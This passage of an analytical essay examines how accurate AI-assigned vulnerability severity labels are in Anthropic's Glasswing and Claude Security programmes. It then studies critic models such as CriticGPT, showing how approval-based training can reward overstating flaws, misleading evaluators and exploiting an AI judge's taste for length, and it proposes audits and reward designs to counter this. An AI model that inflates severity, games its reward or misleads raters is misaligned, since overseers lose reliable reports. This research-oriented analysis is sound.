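$$P(\text{real and severe}) = P(\text{real}) \times P(\text{severe} \mid \text{real}) \approx 0.906 \times 0.689 \approx 0.624.$$

A person who saw one of these labels could be about 91% sure that the flaw existed but only 62% sure that it was as serious as the label implied. Overrated flaws were three times as common as false alarms, so a team that measured only how many flags were real would have missed most of the labels' errors.

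The May figures alone don't prove that Claude systematically exaggerates severity. They cover only findings that Claude rated high or critical, so they can reveal overstatement but not understatement. If two equally good experts rated the same flaws with some random error, the flaws that one expert rated highest would also tend to get lower ratings from the other. Detecting a bias requires checking the findings that Claude rated low as well.

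### Why April looked better

Part of the gap between April's 89% and May's 62.4% comes from what each figure counts. April's measures exact agreement on severity, while May's measures the share of findings that stayed in the top two levels and counts false alarms as failures. Leaving out the false alarms raises May's figure only to 68.9%. If most of April's 198 reports were rated high or critical, at most about 11% can have dropped out of the top two levels, compared with 31% of the real flaws in May. April's sample was small, but its margin of error is only about four points.

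The way reports were selected could explain much of the rest. Before anyone reviewed a report, a second Mythos agent checked whether the flaw was "real and interesting", and Anthropic sent the most severe reports to human reviewers first. Also, most of the early findings that Carlini and colleagues discuss were memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the memory it should use. These are unusually easy to verify because a standard tool detects them when the program runs. By May, the reviewers had probably moved on to flaws whose consequences were harder to judge.

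The assessors also differed, with contractors checking the April reports and the six firms doing most of the May assessments. The firms reproduced each flaw and assessed its severity again. If the contractors saw Claude's rating before choosing their own, they may have kept it in borderline cases, as the translators probably did with GPT-4's "minor" and "major" labels. Anthropic could test this by hiding Claude's rating from a random half of the reviewers.

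### Schneier's objection about false alarms

Soon after the April figures appeared, Bruce Schneier and David Lie objected in Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that nobody outside Anthropic knew how often the model flagged sound code. They pointed to research on similar models, in which an AI that detected nearly every real bug also reported plausible but nonexistent vulnerabilities in patched code. They argued that readers couldn't tell whether the published successes were typical without knowing the false-alarm rate of the unfiltered output.

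They were right about the April figure, because reviewers could agree with Claude on the severity of every real flaw even if it had raised ten false alarms for each one. The May update partly addressed the objection by reporting that 9.4% of the assessed high and critical findings were not real. According to Anthropic's dashboard, 94.2% of the 6,376 findings that outside firms had reviewed by 2 November were confirmed as real.

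Neither figure describes the unfiltered output. By November, Anthropic (2026) had counted 37,966 candidate findings, so the firms had reviewed only about one in six, and those were not a random sample. The rate after filtering is what matters to someone who receives only filtered flags. Schneier and Lie wanted to know how much skilled human work the model still needs, which also depends on the discarded flags.

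Anthropic also defines "real" broadly. The category includes duplicates of known bugs and "won't fix" findings, which are real flaws that the project's maintainers are unlikely to address, for example because the affected code is practically unreachable. Some of these resemble nitpicks more than useful flags.

Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck has followed the programme critically. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) questions the 94.2% figure because Anthropic has marked 1,654 findings as duplicates and withdrawn 419. The duplicates don't contradict the figure, because Anthropic's definition counts them as real. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German news report, checked VulnCheck's criticism against the dashboard and found only part of it justified.

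VulnCheck's figures from curl, a widely used program for transferring data, are harder to dismiss. They concern OSS Scanner, a newer Anthropic service that leaves more of the checking to maintainers. Curl's maintainers had assessed 25 of the 34 published reports. They confirmed six (24%) as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and decided that the other 19 were not vulnerabilities. This is one project, and some of the rejected reports may describe ordinary bugs. Maintainers may also keep reports of serious flaws private until they have a fix. Even so, the figures show that a rate outside firms measured on selected findings may not hold for unreviewed reports to a particular project.

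### Claude and the outside firms

The dashboard records up to three severity ratings for each finding. Claude gives the first when it analyses the flaw, an outside firm may give the second, and the project's maintainers may give the third. The next table compares the first two for 1,868 findings, as of 2 November.

| Claude's rating | Firm: critical | Firm: high | Firm: medium | Firm: low | Total |
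|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 170 | 110 | 8 | 14 | 302 |
| High | 14 | 1,079 | 23 | 12 | 1,128 |
| Medium | 2 | 33 | 367 | 2 | 404 |
| Low | 3 | 0 | 4 | 27 | 34 |

Claude's severity ratings match the firms' exactly for 88.0% of findings and are within one level for 97.9%, almost the same as in April. The second figure is weak evidence of accuracy, because the firms rated so many findings "high" that giving every finding that rating would have been within one level 97.1% of the time. Doing so would have matched exactly only 65.4% of the time, so the 88.0% shows that Claude distinguishes between severity levels.

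This table includes findings at every level, so it can reveal a bias that the May figures couldn't. Claude's rating was higher than the firm's for 169 findings and lower for 56. Most of the excess is at the critical level. Claude rated 302 findings critical, and the firms kept 170 of those (56%) at that level. The firms rated 189 findings critical in total. Claude's ratings show almost no net inflation at the boundary between medium and high, with 1,430 findings in the top two levels to the firms' 1,411.

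That last result is hard to reconcile with the May update. Of the findings in the table that Claude rated high or critical, the firms kept 96% in the top two levels, compared with 68.9% of the real flaws in May. Claude's ratings may have improved, since the newer figures include findings by later models. But the table covers only findings on Anthropic's disclosure ledger, which lists those the company has reported or plans to report. These make up 1,868 of the 6,009 findings that firms had confirmed as real. Anthropic prioritizes reporting critical and high findings, so those that firms downgraded may be less likely to appear in the table.

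This effect could be strong. If Anthropic had put all 1,094 severe flaws in the May numbers on the ledger but only 46 of the 493 downgraded ones, agreement would have appeared to be 96% without any change in Claude's ratings. Selection probably isn't the whole explanation, because the ledger also contains 402 findings that firms rated medium. Publishing the same table for all 6,009 confirmed findings would settle the question.

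### Maintainers and disagreement among humans

*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares severity ratings for findings rated by both Claude and a maintainer. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%.

Anthropic attributes such gaps to context, since Claude rates flaws without seeing each project's own severity rules. Those rules differ, so one maintainer may call a flaw critical that another would call low. Garrity suspects that Claude is making a generic judgment and might do better with instructions from a specialist in severity. Garrity also complained earlier, in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (2026), that the ledger omits the CVSS details behind each rating. Without them, an outsider can't tell whether Claude and a maintainer disagreed about the flaw itself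 or used different scales. Training may also reward a critic for overstating flaws, but these figures don't show whether that or missing context caused the gaps.

How much of the gap counts as Claude's error depends on how far human experts disagree with each other. Anthropic sends each finding to only one of its six firms, so its figures don't show how often two firms would agree. A rough estimate suggests that firms and maintainers differ widely. Suppose the firms would treat the findings in Garrity's comparison as they treated those in the table, where they kept 96% of Claude's high and critical ratings and raised 8.7% of its lower ones to those levels. The share they placed in the top two levels would be

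$$0.915 \times 0.96 + 0.085 \times 0.087 \approx 0.89.$$

That is 89%, compared with 51% for the maintainers. By this estimate, the two groups of human experts, the firms and the maintainers, disagree with each other far more than the firms disagree with Claude. The estimate is fragile because the two groups did not rate the same set of findings. Maintainers' ratings usually come from published security advisories, which cover only some flaws, and the firms never reviewed findings that Anthropic reported directly.

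Neither group's ratings can simply be taken as correct. Maintainers know how people use their software but may have reasons to play down its flaws. The firms are more detached but may know less about each project. When Anthropic and a maintainer disagree, Anthropic generally defers to the maintainer, with exceptions such as when there is credible evidence that attackers are already using the flaw. Having two firms rate the same random sample of findings, without seeing Claude's ratings or each other's, would better measure how much humans disagree.

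### A queue with too few reviewers

Severity labels matter most when there are more flagged flaws than people can handle. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to maintainers and knew of 629 they had patched. By May, several maintainers had already told the company they were badly short of time, and some had asked it to report flaws more slowly.

If the firms' ratings are correct, a team that reviews ten of the table's 1,868 findings a week could use those ratings to review all 189 critical flaws in 19 weeks. If it used Claude's ratings instead and reviewed the 302 findings Claude labeled critical in random order, it would reach only about 107 of the 189 in that time. Reviewing all 302 would take 30 weeks and would still miss 19 critical flaws that Claude rated lower.

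Claude's labels would still help a great deal. Without them, the team would have reached only about 19 critical flaws in the first 19 weeks. Much of the extra work wouldn't be wasted, since 110 of the 132 overrated findings were actually high severity. The problem is that one label mixes urgent flaws with less urgent ones.

Maintainers who find that four in ten "critical" reports aren't critical may also start to ignore the label, as hospital staff sometimes do with drug alerts. This risk is greater for the 3,225 findings that Anthropic has reported directly to maintainers, because no outside firm checked Claude's ratings first.

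### How Claude Security defines its labels

Anthropic also sells Claude Security, a service that scans a company's own code. It rates each flaw by how exploitable it is in that codebase, so the same type of flaw can get different ratings in different programs. In mid-October 2026, Anthropic's *Use Claude Security* described three severity levels, but Anthropic had replaced them with four by the end of the month.

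| Label | Earlier criteria | Newer criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | No such level | Anyone can exploit it over the network, with no login, victim's action or special conditions, and can both read and change data |
| High | Anyone can exploit it remotely in the default setup, with no meaningful preconditions | Serious harm, but the attacker needs a login or a victim's action, or the damage is partial |
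| Medium | The attacker needs a login, or one or two other realistic conditions must hold | Limited harm, with one realistic precondition, such as a login |
| Low | Three or more preconditions, local access only, or no demonstrated attack path | Limited harm, and the attacker needs a login or network proximity plus conditions outside their control |

The earlier criteria mostly covered how hard the attack was, with little about the damage. They also rated a flaw as low severity if no attack path had been demonstrated, however much harm it might do, so doubt about a flaw affected its severity rating. The newer criteria cover both difficulty and damage, and incomplete evidence alone doesn't lower a rating.

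The change also moves the boundaries between ratings. A flaw that lets any logged-in customer read and change the shop's whole database was medium under the earlier criteria, because the attacker needs a login, but is high under the newer ones. A company could therefore see more "high" findings in November than in September even if the number of dangerous flaws had not risen. Projects created before the change keep the earlier criteria, so one company could be using both scales at once.

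To supply the missing context that Anthropic blames for disagreements with maintainers, Claude now also writes a threat model for each project, which describes how attackers might reach the system and what they could harm. The company's staff can correct it, for instance by noting that only employees can reach a certain page. Claude then uses the threat model to decide which flaws to flag and how to rate them. This should reduce overstatement, but it also adds a new source of error. Anthropic warns that, in a related tool, a wrong statement in a threat model can hide a vulnerability from a later scan.

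### What happened to the confidence rating

Claude Security was originally meant to show confidence as well. Anthropic's *Making frontier cybersecurity capabilities available to defenders* (2026), which announced the service in February, said each finding would have a confidence rating because it is often hard to tell from source code alone whether a problem is real. In April, Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta* (2026) described the rating as Claude's confidence that the vulnerability is real. A product page from June, Anthropic's *Claude Security*, still presented both severity and confidence ratings as a way to give teams "a short, ranked list".

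Neither October version of the help page lists confidence as a field of a finding. By late November, Anthropic's product page, *Claude Security*, mentioned severity ratings but not confidence. As of early December, the separate Claude Security plugin, which runs inside Anthropic's coding tool, reports both severity and confidence for every finding, but the main service apparently doesn't report confidence.

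The newer help page lists two fields that partly fill the gap. "Evidence" gives the files and lines Claude relied on, and "Why Claude believes it" explains how an attack would work and what it would require. The DeepMind fact-checkers did better with evidence than with the AI's full output, so "Evidence" may be the more useful field, though nobody seems to have tested either with Claude Security's users.

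A confidence rating might not have helped much with the findings a team sees, because Claude tries to disprove each finding before showing it. If more than nine in ten of the remaining findings are real, as in Anthropic's open-source work, most of them would deserve nearly the same high score. The severity rating is much less certain, and a score for whether the flaw exists doesn't measure that uncertainty. A more informative label for a finding like those on the dashboard would be "critical: outside experts agreed with this rating 56% of the time, and rated most of the others high". Anthropic already has the data to label open-source findings this way, but it would need new expert ratings to learn whether the same percentages apply to its customers' private code.

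## CriticGPT and the incentive to overstate flaws

Missing context may explain why Claude rated vulnerabilities as more severe than maintainers did, but training could produce the same gap. If people reward a critic for flags that seem important, it can get more reward by exaggerating flaws. CriticGPT, which OpenAI described in 2024, is a well-documented example of a critic trained on human ratings, though it is now old. It was based on GPT-4 and reviewed short pieces of code that it couldn't run. It displayed no confidence scores or severity labels, so any overstatement was in the wording of its comments.

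### How ratings trained the critic

CriticGPT read a question and ChatGPT's answer, quoted parts of the answer and commented on what was wrong with them. For most of its training data, a contractor inserted a subtle bug into one of ChatGPT's answers, then described the bug as if they had found it in a code review (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). Contractors also had to confirm that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, though the researchers didn't strictly enforce this.

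The same contractor then compared four critiques of the altered code, three from models and one made from the contractor's own description of the bug. The form asked for ratings from 1 to 7 on whether each critique:

- pointed out the inserted bug;
- missed any clear and severe problem;
- contained a nitpick;
- contained a fake problem;
- was concise;
- was good overall, relative to the others.

The researchers trained a reward model to predict the overall ratings, then trained CriticGPT to write critiques that this model scored highly. CriticGPT therefore learned from predicted ratings rather than from what happened when anyone used the code.

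Contractors typically rated their own critiques higher than independent raters did. This didn't favour CriticGPT, whose critiques were compared with theirs, but it suggests that people shouldn't judge their own descriptions of flaws.

### Bugs caught and false alarms raised

On code with inserted bugs, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. CriticGPT also caught many more of the bugs than contractors did, although the contractors spent a median of about 50 minutes on each answer. On bugs that ChatGPT had made on its own, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques 63% of the time. These bugs are more realistic than inserted ones, but a person had already found each of them, so the set excludes bugs that people miss.

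The more comments a critique made, the more likely it was to catch a given bug and the more likely it was to include a nitpick or a false alarm. McAleese and colleagues managed this trade-off with a search that generated 28 candidate critiques and picked the one with the highest value of

$$\text{reward model's score} + \lambda \times \text{number of quoted passages}.$$

Suppose one candidate critique has two comments and a score of 1.0, and another has five comments and a score of 0.4. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the short critique has the higher total, 1.2 to 0.9. With $\lambda = 0.3$, the long one does, 1.9 to 1.6. The settings the researchers tried gave between two and five comments on average. They don't know which setting is best for RLHF, because finding out would mean collecting separate ratings and training a separate model for each one.

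A reward that counts only the flaws caught can encourage a model to criticize too much. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model that was rewarded for covering as many human criticisms as possible and learned to produce far too many critiques. When the reward also accounted for precision, the model eventually learned to repeat identical critiques.

McAleese and colleagues also tested teams in which a contractor started from CriticGPT's comments and could keep, delete, edit or add to them. Teams wrote more comprehensive critiques than contractors alone and made fewer spurious claims than CriticGPT alone. At a given level of comprehensiveness, teams made fewer spurious claims than CriticGPT did with any setting of the search.

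People can remove many false alarms, but overstated flaws are harder to deal with because deleting the comment would lose a real bug. Contractors often kept comments unchanged or deleted them, but edited the wording less often. A real bug with an exaggerated description would therefore have a good chance of reaching the final critique.

### Answers once rated "flawless"

CriticGPT also reviewed a large set of ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When it reported a problem, another person reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate test without critiques, a second contractor gave "flawless" answers similarly low ratings only 6% of the time.

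The fourfold gap probably overstates how much the critiques helped reviewers notice problems. The 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT reported a problem, whereas the 6% seems to cover "flawless" answers in general. If CriticGPT had reported problems in half the answers, including every answer that unaided reviewers would rate poorly, those reviewers would have rated 12% of that half poorly.

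Some reviewers may also have lowered a rating because the critique made a small problem sound serious. Exaggeration would raise the 24% just as finding a real problem would, and nobody compared the new ratings with an expert's judgment of how much each problem mattered. The first contractors surely missed some real problems, and the result is good evidence that critiques change ratings, but it doesn't show how many of the lower ratings were deserved.

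In one experiment with known correct answers, contractors had 20 minutes to pick which of two solutions to a hard programming problem passed the tests, without running the code. Critiques did not help them significantly. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic was at a disadvantage, since ChatGPT had needed many attempts to produce a passing solution while the critic wrote only one critique of each solution. A current critic might do better, but the result is a reason not to treat a preference for critiques as proof that they improve judgments.

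### When overstating a flaw pays

Suppose a critic finds a real but minor flaw and can describe it as minor or major. Calling it major earns $a$ extra points of reward if nobody checks the severity, and loses $b$ points if someone checks and catches the overstatement. If the probability of a check is $q$, the expected gain from overstating is

$$(1-q)\,a - q\,b,$$

which is positive when

$$q < \frac{a}{a+b}.$$

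With $a = 1$ and $b = 3$, the threshold is 25%. If raters check 20% of such flaws, overstating one gains 0.2 points on average, and if they check 30%, it loses 0.2.

This is a simplified model, and nobody has measured $a$ or $b$ for a real critic. It doesn't assume that the critic plans anything, because training reinforces whatever wording has earned more reward. A reward model can also fail to reflect which overstatements raters caught. If raters catch one overstatement in five, and the reward model can't predict which one from the text, it learns to give every overstatement the average bonus of 0.2.

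The 25% threshold also assumes that every check exposes the overstatement. A rater can confirm that line 14 can divide by zero without learning whether a customer with no orders ever reaches that line or how much a crash would matter. If checks reveal only half of the overstatements, raters have to check 50% of the flaws to remove the incentive. Checks may reveal fewer than half for borderline flaws, given that translators who marked the same error twice gave it the same severity only about 58% of the time.

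Borderline flaws create a further problem. Let $m$ be the probability that an expert would call the flaw major. The critic loses points only if someone checks and the expert disagrees, so the "major" label pays when

$$q\,(1-m) < \frac{a}{a+b}.$$

At the 25% threshold, a critic would gain by calling a flaw major if there were any real chance of an expert agreeing, even if nine experts in ten would call it minor. Raters would have to check half of the flaws for the critic to gain only when most experts would agree with the label.

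Raters have more reason to check a flag that sounds serious, which weakens the incentive to overstate. The incentive depends on how often they check flags labelled major, rather than flags in general. If they check 10% of minor flags and 40% of major ones, overstating loses 0.6 points on average. The incentive to exaggerate would then be strongest when a check is slow or needs rare expertise.

### What CriticGPT's training discouraged

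The inserted bugs probably limited exaggeration. A contractor who knows of a real bug can see whether a critique found it, so a dramatic critique that misses the bug should get a low rating. Contractors agreed more about whether a critique included the known bug than about its other qualities. Critics trained only on unmodified code performed much worse, and McAleese and colleagues suspect that the less consistent ratings produced a worse reward model.

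The instructions also told contractors to favour accurate, concise critiques without nitpicks. Before the researchers added the search, CriticGPT made fewer spurious claims than ChatGPT but could be less comprehensive. Training on approval therefore doesn't necessarily produce a critic that flags everything.

However, penalizing nitpicks can encourage a critic to overstate flaws. The critic can avoid the penalty by dropping a trivial flag or by convincing the rater that the flaw is important. In the model above, the avoided penalty becomes part of $a$, the gain from overstating.

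The form had no question about whether a critique described a flaw's severity correctly, and the training never compared claims about severity with an outcome. The researchers did have severity ratings for the bugs themselves, and inserted bugs were rated more severe on average than the ones ChatGPT made. But they don't report comparing those ratings with the critic's wording.

That difference in severity could itself lead a critic to overstate flaws. Most of CriticGPT's training examples contained a planted bug, so it may have learned to treat any code it reviewed as likely to contain a serious bug. Its comments on ordinary code would then be too alarming even if raters had never rewarded exaggeration.

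McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that CriticGPT sometimes overstates the severity of issues. In one sample, a function was supposed to open only files in a particular directory. CriticGPT correctly pointed out that an attacker could get around the function's check with a similarly named directory. It also warned that opening files in read-only mode "could create unintended vulnerabilities or restrictions", although read-only is a reasonable choice for such a function. The paper doesn't count these overstatements or compare them with the model's comments before training, so it doesn't show that training caused them.

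### Wrong answers that convince evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports that training a model on human approval can make its mistakes harder to spot. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer about a long story and ten to judge each program, using work from models before and after this training. They approved the trained models' work more often, though it was barely more correct. The share of wrong programs they approved rose from 30% to 48%. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and often passed the simple tests that evaluators wrote.

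These models wrote answers rather than critiques, and the experiment has serious flaws. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that training on the story task cut the stories so short that the model couldn't have worked out the answer in about 87% of cases. The reward model received none of the story. When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full text and switched to a newer language model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

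They blame the missing text for the original result, but in their own follow-up with the newer model and the shortened stories, accuracy stayed near chance and did not fall as the reward rose, so the choice of model mattered too. They reran only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the human evaluations. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but it is unclear how strongly ordinary training produces the effect.

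The missing text still matters for critics, because a model that can't know the right answer can increase its reward only by sounding right. A critic that sees only the function around line 14 has a similar problem when it must judge how serious the crash would be. Trębacz and colleagues found that a reviewer with access to the whole codebase and the ability to run code caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. Better information could also reduce severity inflation by giving the critic evidence on which to base its rating.

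### Critics trained on approval or on results

Newer experiments with critics replace the human rater with an AI judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, describes an experiment in which one model solved mathematics problems while a critic argued that the solution was wrong. A weaker AI judge voted eight times on each solution, and the critic's reward was the share of votes against the solution. The critic therefore earned more for making a solution look wrong, even when it was right.

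In early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer comments and won on almost all the problems by exploiting the judge's preference for long text. Penalizing comments that exceeded a word limit, which was at most 150, fixed this. The judge's ability to tell right solutions from wrong ones then stayed about the same throughout training, and the solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic. Kenton and colleagues think a critic will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers add restrictions of this kind.

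In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) trained some critics on an AI judge's preferences between critiques, and others on how often the judge preferred a revised answer to the original. They scored each critic by the percentage of revisions that were better than the original, counting ties as half. A critic based on Llama 3 scored 84.3 after training on revision results, 72.9 after training on preferences between critiques, and 75.8 with no extra training. Across five base models, training on revision results always gave the highest score, while training on preferences between critiques raised the score for only three.

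People preferred the approval-trained critic's critiques to those of the untrained model or a larger one, but the resulting revisions were about equally good. Yu and colleagues describe the approval-trained critiques as richer and more thorough, but often vague and occasionally wrong. This fits the idea that training on approval rewards critiques for looking useful.

Training on revisions has its own weakness, because its measure gives the critic as much credit for a revision that fixes a typo as for one that fixes a crash. Calling the typo "critical" carries no penalty if the revised answer is the same, and may help the critic if it makes the other model more likely to fix the typo.

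The exact reward also affects how aggressive a critic becomes. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, found that rewarding a critic only for correct revisions made it too conservative, and it encouraged the other model to keep its wrong answers. They then tried giving 1 point when a wrong answer became right, 0.2 when a right answer stayed right and nothing otherwise. This made the critic too aggressive, which put right answers at risk.

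A short calculation shows why. Suppose criticism repairs half of all wrong answers and spoils half of all right ones. If an answer is wrong with probability $w$, criticizing it improves expected accuracy only when $0.5w > 0.5(1-w)$, or $w > 50\%$. Under this reward, criticism pays when

$$0.5\,w > 0.2 \times 0.5\,(1-w),$$

which holds for any $w$ above about 17%. Xi and colleagues got better results by first rewarding the critic for correctly judging whether an answer was right, then adding the reward for revisions. *RefCritic* (2025) also rewards both.

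Other designs still do not score severity. *ProCrit* (2026) rewards a critic's feedback only if it leads to a verifiable correction, and does not penalize other feedback. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) includes a reward based on whether the critique targets a real weakness and whether that weakness improves, but not on whether the critic described its severity correctly.

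No published experiment seems to have directly measured whether training on approval inflates severity labels. A proper test would start two critics from the same model, train one on approval and the other on expert severity ratings, and have both label the same known flaws before and after training. If approval causes inflation, the approval-trained critic's labels should rise further above those of experts who haven't seen the critic's labels. Counting all "critical" labels wouldn't be enough, since a better critic might find more serious flaws.

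### Auditing flags after the fact

Developers could wait to see a flaw's effects before judging whether its label was right. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a similar idea with shopping chatbots. They used feedback from AI models to train two chatbots, one on feedback given right after a conversation and the other on feedback given after a simulated purchase and its outcome. They then tested both chatbots with 200 people.

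| | Immediate feedback | Feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Buyers' regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People couldn't tell the chatbots apart until they learned whether the product met their requirements. Raters may have the same trouble telling an honest severity label from an inflated one.

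If a critic overstates a flaw and a rater rejects good code as a result, nobody runs the code and the mistake stays hidden. Audits therefore have to include rejected work. Even running the code may not show whether a flag was inflated, because some flaws take years to cause trouble, if they ever do.

A developer could shorten the wait through simulation, by running the crash test suggested earlier for line 14 and showing the rater the result before they rate the flag. Liang and colleagues argue that even an imperfect simulation helps as long as the model being trained can't influence it, so the simulation should start from the code rather than the critic's account of the danger.

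Audits can be rare if the penalty is high. With a 5% chance of an audit and a gain of 1 point, a penalty above 19 points removes the incentive to overstate a flaw that is certainly minor. But a penalty that large magnifies the effect of every auditing error, and a cautious critic might learn to call serious flaws minor.

### Rating severity independently

A more direct remedy is to have experts rate each flaw without seeing the critic's label, then reward the critic for matching their ratings. This penalizes understatement as well as overstatement. The experts should see a neutral description, such as "line 14 divides by the number of orders", because hiding the label does little good if the description still calls the flaw dangerous. They also shouldn't be the people who planted or first described the flaw.

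Experts disagree about severity, as the gap between security firms and maintainers suggests, so matching a single expert would push the critic towards that person's habits. It would be better to define each level by its consequences, as Cloudflare does, collect several ratings and have the critic state the probability that an expert would call the flaw major. The Brier score could then reward the critic for reporting 40% on a borderline flaw when that is its actual estimate. Expert time is expensive, but experts would need to rate only a random sample of flags, provided the critic can't tell which flags are in it.

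### Rewarding better final judgments

The third possibility is to reward the critic for improving the rater's judgment of the whole work. If $g_0$ is the grade a rater would give without the critique, $g_1$ the grade with it and $t$ the grade experts settle on after careful study, the reward could be

$$(g_0 - t)^2 - (g_1 - t)^2.$$

Suppose the function deserves 80 out of 100 and a rater without help would give it 90. If the critic honestly labels the flaw "minor" and the rater lowers the grade to 80, the critic earns 100 points. If the critic labels the flaw "critical" and the rater lowers the grade to 50, the critic loses 800 points.

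This works only if raters respond sensibly to honest labels. A stubborn rater might lower the grade only to 88 for a "minor" flag but to 80 for a "critical" one. The critic would earn 36 points for the honest label and 100 for the exaggerated one, so it would learn to overstate flaws to compensate, much as Vodrahalli and colleagues exaggerated confidence to get people to take good advice. Grades might improve for a while, but the labels would mislead anyone who took them literally.

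The signal is also weak. If a critique raises raters' accuracy from 70% to 75%, measuring that gain with a standard error of 2.5 points takes about 640 judgments with the critique and 640 without it. Kenton and colleagues tried training a critic to convince their AI judge of the correct verdict. The critic learned, but slowly, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were noisy and hard to change. Human raters would be slower than an AI judge and far more expensive.

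Raters' final judgments are therefore more practical as a test of a critic than as a training reward. A developer could train several critics on independent severity ratings, give each critic to a different group of raters, and keep the one whose raters' grades come closest to the experts' grades.
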